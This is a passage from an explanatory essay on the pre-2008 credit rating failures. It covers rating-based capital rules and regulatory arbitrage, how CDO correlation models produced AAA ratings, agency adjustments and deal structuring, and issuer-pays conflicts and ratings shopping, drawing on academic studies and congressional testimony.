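Jones & Laughlin had to give up a quarter of its borrowing to get the rating it wanted. A bank arranging a mortgage security could do so much more easily, by resizing the tranches. That flexibility helps explain why AAA ratings were common among structured securities and rare among corporate bonds. By mid-2007, the United States alone had 37,000 AAA-rated structured issues, according to Coval and colleagues.

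The agencies' business shifted accordingly. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products and 32% from its traditional corporate bond work. The growth in structured products came mainly from newer types. *The Rise and Fall of Demand for Securitizations* (Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam, 2014) classes CDOs and securities backed by subprime and other nonprime mortgages as "nontraditional". Issuance of these rose from $98 billion in the last quarter of 2002 to $420 billion in the last quarter of 2006. Issuance of older types, backed by debts such as credit cards and commercial mortgages, roughly doubled.

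Arrangers would want big senior tranches even in an unregulated market, since buyers accept less interest on debt they consider safe, so a large AAA share does not by itself prove that the rules were responsible. The rules did give some buyers an additional reason to want senior tranches.

### The highest yield for the same capital

In November 2001 US bank regulators tied the capital a bank needed against a securitisation tranche to the tranche's rating. Their stated aim was to match capital "more closely to a banking organization's relative risk of loss" (*Risk-Based Capital Guidelines*, Federal Register, 2001). Under the rule, a bank needed $1.6 million of capital to hold $100 million of AAA or AA tranches. It still needed the standard $8 million to hold $100 million of AAA corporate bonds, which the rule didn't cover.

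Investors did not price all AAA debt alike. Chernenko and colleagues calculated average spreads over a benchmark rate from the start of 2004 to the middle of 2007. The table combines these spreads with the capital requirements, on the assumption that the bank borrows at the benchmark rate and suffers no losses.

| $100 million of | Spread (basis points) | Yearly income above funding cost | Capital needed | Income as a share of capital |
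|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA corporate bonds | 4 | $40,000 | $8 million | 0.5% |
| BBB corporate bonds | 37 | $370,000 | $8 million | 4.6% |
| AAA consumer-debt securities | 9 | $90,000 | $1.6 million | 5.6% |
| AAA nonprime mortgage securities | 22 | $220,000 | $1.6 million | 13.8% |
| AAA CDO tranches | 34 | $340,000 | $1.6 million | 21.3% |

Suppose a bank has $8 million of spare capital. It can hold either $100 million of AAA corporate bonds and earn $40,000 a year above its funding cost, or $500 million of AAA CDO tranches and earn $1.7 million. The tranches earn more partly because their capital requirement is lower and partly because their spread is higher.

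The securities in the last three rows all have the same rating and need the same capital, but the CDO's spread is almost four times that of the consumer-debt security. Investors presumably demanded the extra interest because they thought the CDO was riskier. A bank that bought it took on that risk without needing more capital, so a bank with little capital to spare had good reason to pick the highest-yielding asset with that rating. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage, which means reducing the cost of a rule without reducing the risk the rule is supposed to limit.

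Insurers had a similar incentive, because their lowest capital requirement covered every rating from AAA down to A-. An insurer could move from the safest bonds in that range to the riskiest without raising more capital.

### Whether regulated investors took the opportunity

*Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (Becker and Ivashina, 2012) compared insurers' purchases of new corporate bonds with those of mutual funds and pension funds, which had no rating-based capital requirements. Insurers preferred safer bonds overall, but riskier ones within the investment-grade capital categories. They owned 63% of the three groups' holdings in the lowest-yielding quarter of the market and 86% in the highest-yielding quarter.

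These bonds carried extra risk that their ratings did not fully reflect. Becker and Ivashina measured risk by the price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a bondholder against default. Among bonds in the safest capital category, the quarter that were cheapest to insure had a 1% chance of dropping to a lower category within three months, compared with 6% for the quarter that were most expensive to insure. The bonds insurers favoured did not earn better returns, and their prices were more volatile.

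Several details suggest that capital rules were part of the reason. Insurers with less spare capital reached for yield more. The pattern did not appear among speculative-grade bonds, where capital requirements were much heavier. It also disappeared in the second half of 2007 and returned two years later, which a permanent preference for certain types of bond would not explain. But accounting rules and weak oversight probably contributed too. Insurers could report a bond's promised yield as income as long as the bond did not default, and among listed insurers, those with weaker corporate governance reached for yield more.

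The evidence for securitised debt is similar. *Final Demand for Structured Finance Securities* finds that when low interest rates left some life insurers with unrealised losses in the early 2000s, those insurers went on to hold more securitised debt with high ratings, as one would expect of insurers short of capital. Chernenko and colleagues likewise found that, among the hundred largest insurers, those with weak capital held more of the nontraditional securities.

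The evidence for banks is harder to interpret. *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much* (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2012) estimates that total holdings of highly rated tranches at 231 US bank holding companies grew from $64 billion in 2002 to $228 billion at the end of 2006, after the new capital rule took effect. Yet the median bank's holdings were below 0.2% of its assets. Citigroup's holdings, including those in separate vehicles it sponsored, were about $201 billion, or 10.7% of its assets.

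If low capital requirements alone had driven banks to buy highly rated tranches, many more banks should have bought them. Erel and colleagues found that the big holders were mainly banks that created securitisations themselves. These banks kept an inventory of tranches, knew the market well, and in 2007 may have been left with securities they could not sell. They could also hold senior tranches to reassure investors that the tranches were safe. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?* (2011), favoured this last explanation over regulatory arbitrage.

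But the two explanations overlap. A bank could have shown more confidence by keeping the lowest tranche, but that tranche required more than fifty times as much capital as a AAA one. So even a bank that mainly wanted to reassure its customers had a regulatory reason to do it by keeping AAA securities. Erel and colleagues accept in the later version that their results could fit arbitrage by the banks with the most to gain from it.

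*Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2023) gives the 2001 rule a larger role. Miller reports that banks which had commented on drafts of the rule later raised the share of highly rated tranches in their holdings by about 6 percentage points more than other banks. This shows that interested banks acted on the rule, but they may have commented because they already planned to expand in securitisation.

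Miller also looked for sudden changes in the growth of CDO issuance. For commercial banks, he dates the first change to 17 October 2001, about a week before regulators released the final rule. Investment banks, which the rule did not cover, had no such change then. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because his method found seven changes in each series between 2001 and 2007 and could not have placed the first much earlier than September 2001.

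### Demand that the rules do not explain

The two cleanest experiments, DBRS's recognition and the 1936 ban, affected corporate bonds that investors were already trading, so economists could compare prices before and after a rating gained legal force. They can't make that comparison for most AAA mortgage tranches, because issuers designed them for a market that already had these rules.

Investors who were not subject to the capital rules also bought these securities. Chernenko and colleagues found that in 2007, experienced mutual fund managers put 3.3 percentage points less of their portfolios into nontraditional securitisations than inexperienced managers did. The average share was about 4.5%. Managers who had worked through the market turmoil after Russia's default in 1998 were especially cautious. Capital requirements cannot explain these differences, which suggest that some buyers expected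 house prices to hold up.

Insurers and mutual funds did not lead the boom either. Between mid-2003 and mid-2007, nonprime mortgage securities grew from 8% to 17% of the market for private credit securities, but only from 4.2% to 5.4% of insurers' portfolios. Much of the demand must have come from elsewhere, and other economists have emphasised foreign investors looking for safe assets and institutions looking for a substitute for cash. Some of those buyers also had rating-based mandates, while others may have wanted AAA debt only because it seemed safe.

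Even for a regulated bank, the capital saving alone did not justify buying AAA CDO tranches. Those in the table paid 34 basis points above the benchmark, so expected losses of 0.34% a year would have wiped out the extra income. A bank that foresaw losses that large had no reason to hold the tranches, however little capital they required, unless it expected its creditors or the government to bear the losses.

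## How rating models turned risky mortgages into AAA securities

The losses on a AAA CDO tranche depended on how many borrowers defaulted at once, because the junior tranches could absorb only a limited amount. The agencies used statistical models to estimate how many would. For some securities, a modest error in one model input was enough to move the rating between junk and AAA.

### Two bonds and two claims

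Coval and colleagues explain the method with two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if the borrower defaults, and each has a 10% chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two claims on the pool, each promising $1. The junior claim takes the first dollar of losses, so it pays only if neither bond defaults. The senior claim pays unless both default. Its risk is therefore the probability of a double default:

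P(both default) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each bond's probability of default, and ρ is the default correlation, or how strongly the bonds tend to default together. At ρ = 0 the two defaults are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the bonds always default together.

| Default correlation (ρ) | Risk of the senior claim | Risk of the junior claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

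The two risks always add up to 20%, because correlation doesn't change the pool's average loss of 20 cents. Tranching moves risk from the senior claim to the junior one without removing any. An analyst who assumes a correlation of zero when it is actually 0.2 will predict the pool's average loss correctly but underestimate the senior claim's risk by a factor of almost three. She can estimate p by counting how often similar bonds default, but she needs records from bad years to estimate ρ, because it depends on how often they default together.

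Larger pools produce more safe claims. With three unrelated bonds and three claims, the risks are 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1%, so two-thirds of the money is now in claims safer than the bonds.

A bank can also repackage the junior claims. Suppose it takes two of them, each with a 19% chance of failing, from separate two-bond pools and sells a new senior and a new junior claim against them. The new senior claim fails only if both old junior claims fail. If the pools are unrelated, the chance of that is 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%, which makes the new senior claim safer than the original bonds.

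That result depends on the pools being unrelated. With a correlation of 0.2 between the two junior claims, the new senior claim's risk rises to 6.7%. If the two pools always fail together, it rises to 19%, nearly twice the risk of the original bonds. By contrast, the senior claim from the first round can never be riskier than the bonds in its pool.

### From two bonds to a hundred

A real CDO could hold a hundred debts or more, and Moody's at first handled correlation with a shortcut. Analysts replaced the pool with a smaller number of imaginary bonds that defaulted independently, and called this number the diversity score. Witt, who worked in the firm's CDO group as an analyst and then a managing director, describes the method in *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010).

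In Witt's example, the pool contains 100 corporate bonds of $1 million each, rated BBB, with a 5% chance of default. The senior tranche is $70 million. If analysts treat the pool as ten independent bonds that pay nothing in default, the senior tranche loses money only when four or more of them default. The chance of that is about 0.1%, so the tranche is rated Aa2, two steps below the top grade. If they treat the same pool as 20 independent bonds, the chance falls to about one in 30,000 and the tranche clearly qualifies for AAA. Analysts choose between ten and 20 by judging how correlated the bonds are. The number they choose is called the diversity score. For a large pool of identical bonds with correlation ρ, it could not exceed 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.14 limited it to about seven.

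S&P and Fitch used a different method, the Gaussian copula, and Moody's adopted it in 2005. A computer draws a number for each bond from a bell curve. The number represents how well the borrower is doing, and the bond defaults if the number falls below a cut-off. The analyst sets the cut-off so that each bond defaults as often as its rating implies. She also links the draws, so that when one borrower does badly the others tend to do badly too. The strength of that link is the correlation. After thousands of runs she has a distribution of losses for the whole pool.

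She can then work out how much of the pool qualifies for a AAA rating. Fitch's standard for a seven-year AAA tranche was a 0.08% chance of default. If the pool loses more than 30% of its value in only 0.08% of the runs, the top 70% of the pool can be rated AAA.

Witt disliked the copula because its bell curve makes extreme outcomes very rare, and AAA ratings depend on how likely those outcomes are. He had designed an alternative that built correlation into Moody's older method, but the firm overruled him. He still considered the copula an improvement for pools concentrated in one kind of debt, because the old method assumed that defaults were independent.

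### How errors grow in the second round

Coval and colleagues used a simplified copula to test how sensitive ratings are to the model's inputs. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and repaid half its value if it did. Correlation was 0.20 within a pool and zero between pools. With these inputs, the bonds themselves would rank just below investment grade.

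Coval and colleagues divided each pool into three tranches. The junior tranche took the first 6% of losses and the middle tranche the next 6%. The senior tranche, the remaining 88%, earned AAA, and the middle tranche earned the lowest investment-grade rating. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided that pool in the same way. Everything above the bottom 6% earned AAA. Next they changed one input at a time. The table gives the resulting letter grades without plus and minus signs.

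| Inputs | First-round senior tranche | Second-round middle tranche | Second-round senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.20, default risk 5% | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation 0.40 | A | B | AAA |
| Correlation 0.60 | BBB | C | AAA |
| Default risk 7.5% | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default risk 10% | A | Below the scale | AAA |
| Default risk 12.5% | BBB | Below the scale | B |

If default risk is 7.5% instead of 5%, the original bonds stay within the BB grades, but the second-round middle tranche drops from AAA to BBB. If correlation is 0.40 instead of 0.20, the same tranche falls well into junk. This happens because the first-round middle tranches are thin. Each covers only losses between 6% and 12% of its pool, so a moderate rise in losses can wipe out many of them together.

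The first-round senior tranche also loses its AAA rating when default risk doubles to 10%, but its expected payoff falls by only 0.01%. Investment-grade ratings cover such small differences in risk that a tranche can drop several grades and remain a sound investment. The same change halves the expected payoff of the second-round middle tranche. Coval and colleagues conclude that only an economic catastrophe would seriously damage first-round senior tranches. The weakness they found is in CDOs built from other securities' middle tranches, rather than in securitisation as such.

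Coval and colleagues chose the numbers in the simulation to resemble typical deals, but they do not describe any particular market. The simulation assumes that defaults in different pools are unrelated, which makes the second round look safer than it would be in practice, because the mortgage pools behind a real CDO all depended on American house prices.

### What the agencies assumed about mortgages

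When Moody's began rating CDOs made from many kinds of securitised debt, few such securities had ever defaulted. Witt understood the correlations Moody's adopted in 2000 to be "educated guesses" based on conversations with analysts in each field. By his reconstruction, the model used a default correlation of 0.14 between two securities backed by the same type of home loan, 0.03 between securities backed by prime loans and those backed by subprime loans, and zero between those backed by home loans and those backed by commercial mortgages. Moody's kept essentially the same figures until 2005.

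The assumptions it introduced that June rested on more data. The copula correlation between two subprime securities issued a year apart became 0.27, which is on a different scale from the old correlations. The correlation between subprime and prime securities was still only 0.04. A national fall in house prices would hurt both groups of borrowers, so that low figure makes sense only if such a fall is very unlikely.

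Meanwhile the pools were becoming less varied. Witt recalls that around 2000 a typical CDO of this kind held about a third of its assets in home-loan securities and a quarter in commercial mortgages, with the rest in credit cards, aircraft leases and other debts. After 2001, aircraft leases, mutual fund fees and loans on manufactured homes suffered heavy losses, and investors moved towards mortgages, which looked safer largely because house prices had not yet fallen. The average diversity score of CDOs built from middle-rated securities fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004.

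The agencies' treatment of house prices had the same weakness. Witt says Moody's models used fairly recent data and so implicitly assumed that prices would not fall sharply nationwide. Fitch's staff described a similar assumption on a conference call in March 2007, according to an investment manager whose colleague questioned them. They said their model relied on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices rising by a few per cent a year. They said it would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% for a long time, when the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. This is a customer's account of the call, but Coval and colleagues treat it as evidence of a serious mistake.

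Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings from 1995 to 2005, wrote in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) that the firm had included a house price index in its mortgage model specifically to capture falling prices. He arrived expecting enormous amounts of data, but S&P had no records of how individual loans had performed, so it asked the firms whose securities it rated to supply them. The model it introduced in 1996 used data on about 250,000 loans, and a new version in 2002 or 2003 used about 650,000.

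By then his team was collecting data on 2.8 million loans. Early in 2004, a preliminary analysis suggested that the existing model underestimated the risk of some subprime and Alt-A loans. (Alt-A borrowers had good credit scores but often lacked proof of income or assets.) S&P did not adjust the model until March 2005. Raiter says that management refused in three successive budgets to fund a version based on the larger data set, without giving reasons. To his knowledge, S&P never used one. His group already had more than 90% of the market, so a better model was likely to raise costs and bring in little new business.

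S&P also did not apply improved models to bonds it had already rated. A separate department monitored those bonds using its own criteria, and Raiter says senior managers feared that re-rating them would make ratings unstable and cost the firm revenue. An investor could therefore hold two AAA bonds that S&P had rated with different models, one of which S&P's own analysts considered out of date.

Moody's CDO group also had trouble keeping up. The number of deals was growing by about 50% a year, and Witt had no research staff. He recalls losing a good quantitative analyst to an insurer because his boss would not pay an extra $20,000. The most important input to the CDO models was the rating of each security in the pool, which other analysts had assigned. If Moody's had rated a mortgage security too high, its CDO analysts started with a default probability that was too low. As the simulation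 shows, the second-round tranches were especially sensitive to that error.

### Judgment before the model and after it

Better data alone might not have been enough. In 2005 Moody's began building a new model for subprime securities. Roger Stein, who led the work, described it to staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) in May 2010. The model ran each pool of loans through 1,250 simulated economic scenarios. Moody's took the largest loss and multiplied it by more than two. To be rated AAA, a tranche had to withstand a loss of that size, subject to further analysis of the deal.

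The multiplier came from Moody's own analysts. Stein's team found that a model fitted to past data predicted losses that the mortgage analysts thought were far too low, particularly in the worst cases. So the team adjusted the model until its results matched the analysts' expectations. For example, the team assumed that fewer borrowers would repay their loans early, which left more loans that could default. Stein said the team could have used the market price of insurance against default instead, but those prices were very low at the time.

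His reason for relying on opinion was that the historical data "provided no guidance" about extreme losses. Even a model fitted to data that included the crisis, he said, did not produce large enough losses. This is a reasonable defence of expert judgment, which made the ratings more cautious in this case. But it also means that the most important number in the AAA calculation was an opinion, which people outside the firm could easily mistake for a finding from data.

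Judgment had the opposite effect on CDOs. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses records from one of the three large agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The records include the agency's own model results, so Griffin and Tang could compare the share of each deal that the model supported at AAA with the share that was rated AAA when investors bought it.

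On average, the model supported an AAA rating for 63.4% of a deal, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%, a difference of 12.1 percentage points. The adjustment was positive in 84% of cases, and its average reached 18.2 points in 2007.

Analysts might have had good reasons to depart from the model. According to the agencies' published methods, a committee decides each rating and can consider factors a model may miss, such as an experienced manager, outside insurance or access to emergency cash. Griffin and Tang tested these factors and found that they explained almost none of the variation in adjustments. Deals with more assets in reserve received smaller adjustments, although one would expect larger ones. The adjustments also did not reflect favourable results from the separate analysis of cash flows to each tranche.

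The model's result explained much more of the adjustments. The agency added the most AAA debt to deals where the model supported the least. In the lowest fifth of deals, the model supported a AAA share of only 42.6%, and the agency raised it to 69.4%. In the highest fifth, the actual share was 85.3% and the average adjustment was close to zero. The adjustments made very different pools look alike, as if analysts had started from the usual size of a AAA tranche and worked backwards.

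Deals with large adjustments suffered more severe downgrades than the others, even after Griffin and Tang accounted for the type of CDO and the year of issue. If the analysts had known something useful that the model missed, those deals should have held up at least as well as the rest. Griffin and Tang could not observe everything the analysts saw, and some unmeasured feature of the deals might explain part of the adjustments, but it would have to be one that made analysts more confident in securities that then did worse.

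Griffin and Tang also found a problem in the model's inputs. The agency published the highest default probability it would accept for a AAA tranche, but 91.2% of AAA tranches in CDOs issued before April 2007 met only its AA standard. From about 1 April 2007, new deals followed the published figure, but the agency kept monitoring older deals by the looser standard. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. Given both the adjustments and the looser standard, they estimate that the average AAA tranche should have been rated BBB. Correct ratings would have lowered the value of the 916 deals by about $86 billion.

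*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two departments of a single agency, the one that rated new CDOs and the one that monitored them afterwards. The rating department made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs that benefited most were more likely to be downgraded. Competition may also have raised ratings, since *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that agencies adjusted their results upward when a rival used more lenient assumptions.

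### Building securities to pass

The banks that arranged CDOs had the published criteria and, as Griffin and Tang note, free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could test a deal before asking for a rating. A tranche passed at AAA if it could withstand a larger pool loss than the model predicted in its AAA scenario. If the predicted loss was 30%, a tranche that could withstand 30.72% passed. A bank whose tranche failed could make it slightly smaller and try again. Banks had no reason to leave a wider margin, since they wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

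Offering documents often made the sale conditional on a particular rating, so the bank and the agency had to agree on the rating in advance. Witt says he knew of no analyst at Moody's who was paid as a consultant to design deals, but he accepts that these conditions guaranteed close contact between banks and the agency.

He still defends publishing the method. He argues that it disciplined the agency, since outsiders would probably notice any departure from the rules, and reassured them that the agency was not playing favourites. He concedes that issuers who know the method "will structure their issues to conform to it". The agency that Griffin and Tang studied offers little support for the argument about discipline. Its documents show the stricter AAA standard from at least 2002, but it applied a looser one for about five years without outsiders forcing it to stop.

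Publishing the model also helped banks exploit whatever it ignored. A CDO model treated two securities with the same rating and type as equally risky. If one paid more interest because investors considered it riskier, a bank could put that one in the CDO, collect the extra interest and get the same rating for the CDO's tranches. This practice became known as ratings arbitrage.

Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012), in *Lemons and CDOs*, tested whether banks selected securities in this way. They listed the contents of 528 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 and matched them to a database of more than 84,000 asset-backed securities. Securities inside CDOs had paid more interest when first issued, and their downgrades were at least twice as severe as those of other securities with the same initial rating.

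Some CDOs were synthetic. They held contracts whose payouts depended on how certain securities performed, but did not own the securities, so banks could use the same security in many deals. Securities that appeared in both ordinary and synthetic CDOs did worst, with downgrades about two and a half times as severe as the average. These securities also tended to have ratings from more agencies, so the additional ratings had not kept them out of CDOs.

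Even after Faltin-Traeger and Mayer accounted for initial interest rates and other public information, securities in CDOs had downgrades 50% to 90% more severe than those outside CDOs. Either the banks had information that buyers lacked, or demand for high-yielding securities drew in the worst ones for reasons not captured in the data. The sample covers only CDOs that two bond insurers had insured and a hedge fund had listed online, which may not be typical of the market. Even so, the average record of BBB mortgage securities was a poor guide to how the BBB securities chosen for CDOs would perform.

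### Loans that changed after the models were built

The evidence from the mortgage securities themselves is more mixed. In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) studied 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals issued between 2001 and 2007, nearly 90% of the market. They measured how conservative the ratings were by subordination, the share of a deal that ranks below its AAA tranches. If $850 million of a $1 billion deal is AAA, subordination is 15%.

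The ratings contained useful information. Agencies required more subordination for riskier pools, and pools with more subordination later had more defaults. Standards declined only in the later part of the boom. Adjusted for the risk of the loans, subordination rose from 2001 to 2004, then fell from the start of 2005 until mid-2007. In that period the loans became riskier, but the AAA share of the average deal stayed about the same.

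Ashcraft and colleagues built a simple model of mortgage default using only facts the agencies also had, such as credit scores, loan size relative to the house price, and local unemployment. For each half-year of deals, they fitted the model to data available before those deals were issued. If the ratings had fully reflected this information, the model should not have improved on them. But deals that were risky according to the model did worse than their ratings implied.

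Deals with many low-documentation loans underperformed their ratings especially badly, even compared with deals containing other risky loans. On low-documentation loans, which became more common over the period, the lender accepted much of what borrowers said about their income or assets without full proof. Raiter says that S&P's rating process did not check whether the loan data were accurate either, and that staff were discouraged from using the term "due diligence" because it might expose the firm to liability. The loan sellers promised that the data were correct and agreed to buy back any loans for which they were not.

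One explanation is that lenders had changed how they made loans. Griffin and Tang cite the economists Rajan, Seru and Vig, who attribute inflated loan quality to lenders' growing reliance on hard information, meaning facts that can be recorded in a data file. A lender that keeps a mortgage has reason to check whether the borrower's job is secure and her stated income is plausible. It gains little from checking if it plans to sell the loan to investors who look only at the credit score and a few other numbers. Some borrowers who got loans under the new practice with a score of 620 would therefore have failed checks that earlier borrowers with the same score had passed.

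A model fitted to the older loans will then underestimate defaults on the new ones, even if every number in the file is correct. Adding more old loans does not solve this, because the relationship between the score and the risk has changed. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite several studies that found lenders made riskier loans when they could sell them, which supports the first step of the argument.

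The results for low-documentation loans fit this explanation but do not prove it. Ashcraft and colleagues found that deals backed by these loans underperformed their ratings in every year from 2001, well before the peak of the boom. At least part of the error may therefore have been an ordinary failure to give enough weight to a known risk.

### Whether the losses were foreseeable

The agencies' main defence is that almost nobody predicted how steeply house prices would fall. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated it. He later wrote that S&P had assumed some decline, based on data going back to the Great Depression, but nothing so steep. Moody's said it had raised its loss expectations for subprime pools by about 30% between 2003 and 2006 and had warned repeatedly about weak lending standards.

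Even an honest analyst using the data available in 2006 would probably have underestimated the losses. Witt notes that until March 2007 investors accepted less than 40 basis points of extra interest on AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs, so they weren't expecting large losses. Banks that knew these securities well kept large amounts of them. The default model that Ashcraft and colleagues built also predicted far fewer defaults on the last loans of the boom than occurred, although they had already seen the crisis when they designed it.

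But this defence does not apply to errors unrelated to predicting house prices. The agency in Griffin and Tang's study gave AAA ratings to more debt than its own model supported, and S&P's analysts had evidence in 2004 that their model was too lenient. Moody's increase in loss expectations is also less impressive given that the loans were getting riskier. In April 2007 an analyst at one agency complained in an internal message that its model missed "half" of a deal's risk, according to an SEC report quoted by Coval and colleagues.

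The agencies could have rated the securities more carefully without predicting the fall, because a AAA rating is supposed to hold even in conditions that most people do not expect. Coval and colleagues argue that the agencies should have treated correlation and default risk as uncertain and averaged over a range of plausible values instead of relying on a single estimate. In their simulation, an analyst who thought a correlation of 0.40 was possible could not have rated the second-round middle tranche AAA with any confidence. Far fewer securities would have qualified for AAA under this approach. Raiter believes that even the updated S&P model would have required so much extra protection for the worst loans that many deals would no longer have been worth arranging.

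## How payment and competition pushed ratings upward

An agency that demanded so much extra protection would probably have lost customers. The bank arranging a mortgage security chose which agencies would rate it and paid their fees, so it could take its next deal to a firm with looser criteria. The bank lost money immediately if a rating was too low, but the losses from one that was too high came later and fell on the buyers.

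### Who paid for ratings

For about sixty years the agencies made their money selling manuals to investors. Sources disagree about when they began charging borrowers instead. The archival study of the SEC's 1975 rule dates the change to between 1968 and 1970. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) gives 1970 for Moody's and 1974 for S&P, while *Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2011) puts it in the mid-1970s. The agencies may not have started charging every kind of borrower at the same time. If the 1974 date is right, S&P switched after the SEC published a draft rule requiring brokers to use ratings, which may have made the decision easier.

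Behr and colleagues suggest that photocopiers were part of the reason agencies began charging borrowers instead of subscribers. A subscriber could copy a manual and pass it around, so people who got a copy did not need to buy one. Coffee adds that the agencies could make little profit from subscriptions. A borrower wants as many investors as possible to see its rating, so free copying gives it no reason to stop paying.

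Borrowers also want high ratings, which gives agencies a reason to please them. This incentive was weak for company bonds. According to Coffee, even large companies sold bonds only occasionally, so no client accounted for more than 1% of an agency's business. At a Senate hearing in 2010, Senator Carl Levin quoted a 1995 article on how company treasurers saw the agencies: "You cannot control them, and you cannot escape them."

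Structured finance, the source of 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, gave the customers much more power. According to Coffee, Lehman Brothers alone arranged 10.8% of mortgage securities by value in 2007. Six banks arranged just over half, and twelve arranged more than 80%. These banks constantly brought new deals, so an agency that offended one of them put years of fees at risk.

The banks also gained a third agency to turn to. Fitch's parent company bought several smaller agencies in 2000, and Fitch's share of US credit ratings rose from 20% that year to a peak of 45% in 2006.

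### Shopping among honest agencies

Ratings shopping means seeking ratings from several agencies and using only the most favourable. It can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest.

Suppose a tranche deserves an A rating and the bank wants AAA. Each of three agencies independently has a 30% chance of mistakenly rating it AAA. The chance that all three refuse is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the bank has a 66% chance of getting at least one AAA rating. If investors insist on two AAA ratings, the bank's chance falls to 22%.

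| Chance that one agency errs upward | At least one of three gives AAA | At least two of three give AAA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |

Choosing the highest of several ratings can inflate the result even if no agency rates too high on average. Suppose three agencies rate a tranche independently, and each has a 30% chance of rating it one notch too high and a 30% chance of rating it one notch too low. Each agency's errors average zero, but the highest of the three ratings is on average 0.63 of a notch too high. An investor who sees only that rating can't tell whether the others were lower.

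Requiring two ratings helps only if the agencies make different mistakes. If a shared flawed assumption means all three always err together, the chance of getting two AAA ratings is 30% instead of 22%. The bank then gains nothing by shopping, because all three agencies give the same answer.

In *The Debasement of Ratings*, Calomiris distinguishes inflated ratings, which an agency deliberately sets too high, from low-quality ratings, which rest on flawed measures of risk. Shopping blurs this distinction because the bank turns the agencies' ordinary mistakes into inflation by choosing which ratings investors see.

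### When inflation pays

Skreta and Veldkamp built an economic model of this idea. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) summarises the model, in which agencies report their true estimates but the published ratings can still be biased when the assets are complex. Agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so its issuer gains little from comparing their ratings. They disagree more about a CDO, which corresponds to the lower rows of the table above. More agencies would make the bias worse, because the issuer would have more ratings to choose from.

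In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model, a rating agency can be dishonest. It weighs the extra fee from an inflated rating against the business it would lose if investors found out. Suppose the fee is $500,000 and exposure would cost the agency $100 million. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the expected loss is $1 million, which is more than the fee, so the agency does better to rate honestly. In a boom, few debts default and bad ratings are harder to spot. If the chance of exposure drops to 0.4%, the expected loss falls to $400,000, and the agency gains by inflating the rating. It has even more reason to do so when investors accept high ratings without checking them.

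The decline in standards that Ashcraft and colleagues found between early 2005 and mid-2007 fits this account, because deal volumes, and therefore fees, were highest then.

Both models would apply even if no law mentioned ratings. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) models what happens when rules depend on ratings. It finds that agencies paid by issuers generally publish informative ratings, but can stop gathering information altogether if the regulatory reward for a high rating is large enough.

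In a simplified example, an agency has ten potential customers, five sound borrowers and five risky ones, and can charge each the full value of a high rating. If it investigates and gives high ratings only to the sound five, investors believe the ratings, and each sound borrower saves $3 million in interest. If it rates all ten highly, investors learn nothing and nobody saves any interest. But suppose the rules also make a high rating worth a fixed sum to each borrower, whether or not anyone believes it.

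| Value of a high rating under the rules | Fees from rating honestly | Fees from rating everyone highly |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $3 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| $4 million | $35 million | $40 million |

Above $3 million, the agency earns more by selling uninformative ratings. It also saves the cost of investigating, so the actual threshold would be lower. This is an extreme form of Partnoy's regulatory licence. Below the threshold, the rules still reward high ratings, but the agency has a financial reason to be accurate.

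### What the agencies' own staff wrote

The SEC examined the three large agencies and published its findings in July 2008. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, said the firms had given "insufficient attention to conflicts of interest" and often cut corners when they were short of staff (Langton, 2008, *SEC finds shortcomings in credit rating agencies' disclosure to investors*). The Los Angeles Times' *SEC faults credit-rating companies* reported that the firms had let managers on the research side discuss fees with clients. At two of the firms, staffing for CDOs had not kept up with the number of deals.

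The SEC quoted an analyst who wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", but did not say where she worked. A Senate exhibit later showed that she worked at S&P. SEC chairman Christopher Cox cautioned that linking any single message to a specific problem would take more evidence, CFO magazine reported. The SEC said all the firms had agreed to broad reforms.

The exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010) connect commercial pressure to rating criteria more directly. In August 2004 an S&P employee arranged a meeting about "adjusting criteria" for certain CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". In March 2005 another wrote that S&P could have released a new mortgage model months earlier if staff had not needed to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". Raiter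 had blamed the delay on management's refusal to pay for a better model, and this message suggests a second reason.

Some staff resisted. In June 2005 an S&P employee wrote that changing criteria to win a deal was "a bad idea" that put the whole firm at risk, and that bankers should be told the criteria were not negotiable.

Bankers sometimes brought up fees and ratings together. In June 2007 a Merrill Lynch banker accepted Moody's fees for a CDO on the understanding that Moody's would try to reach "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis did not depend on its fees.

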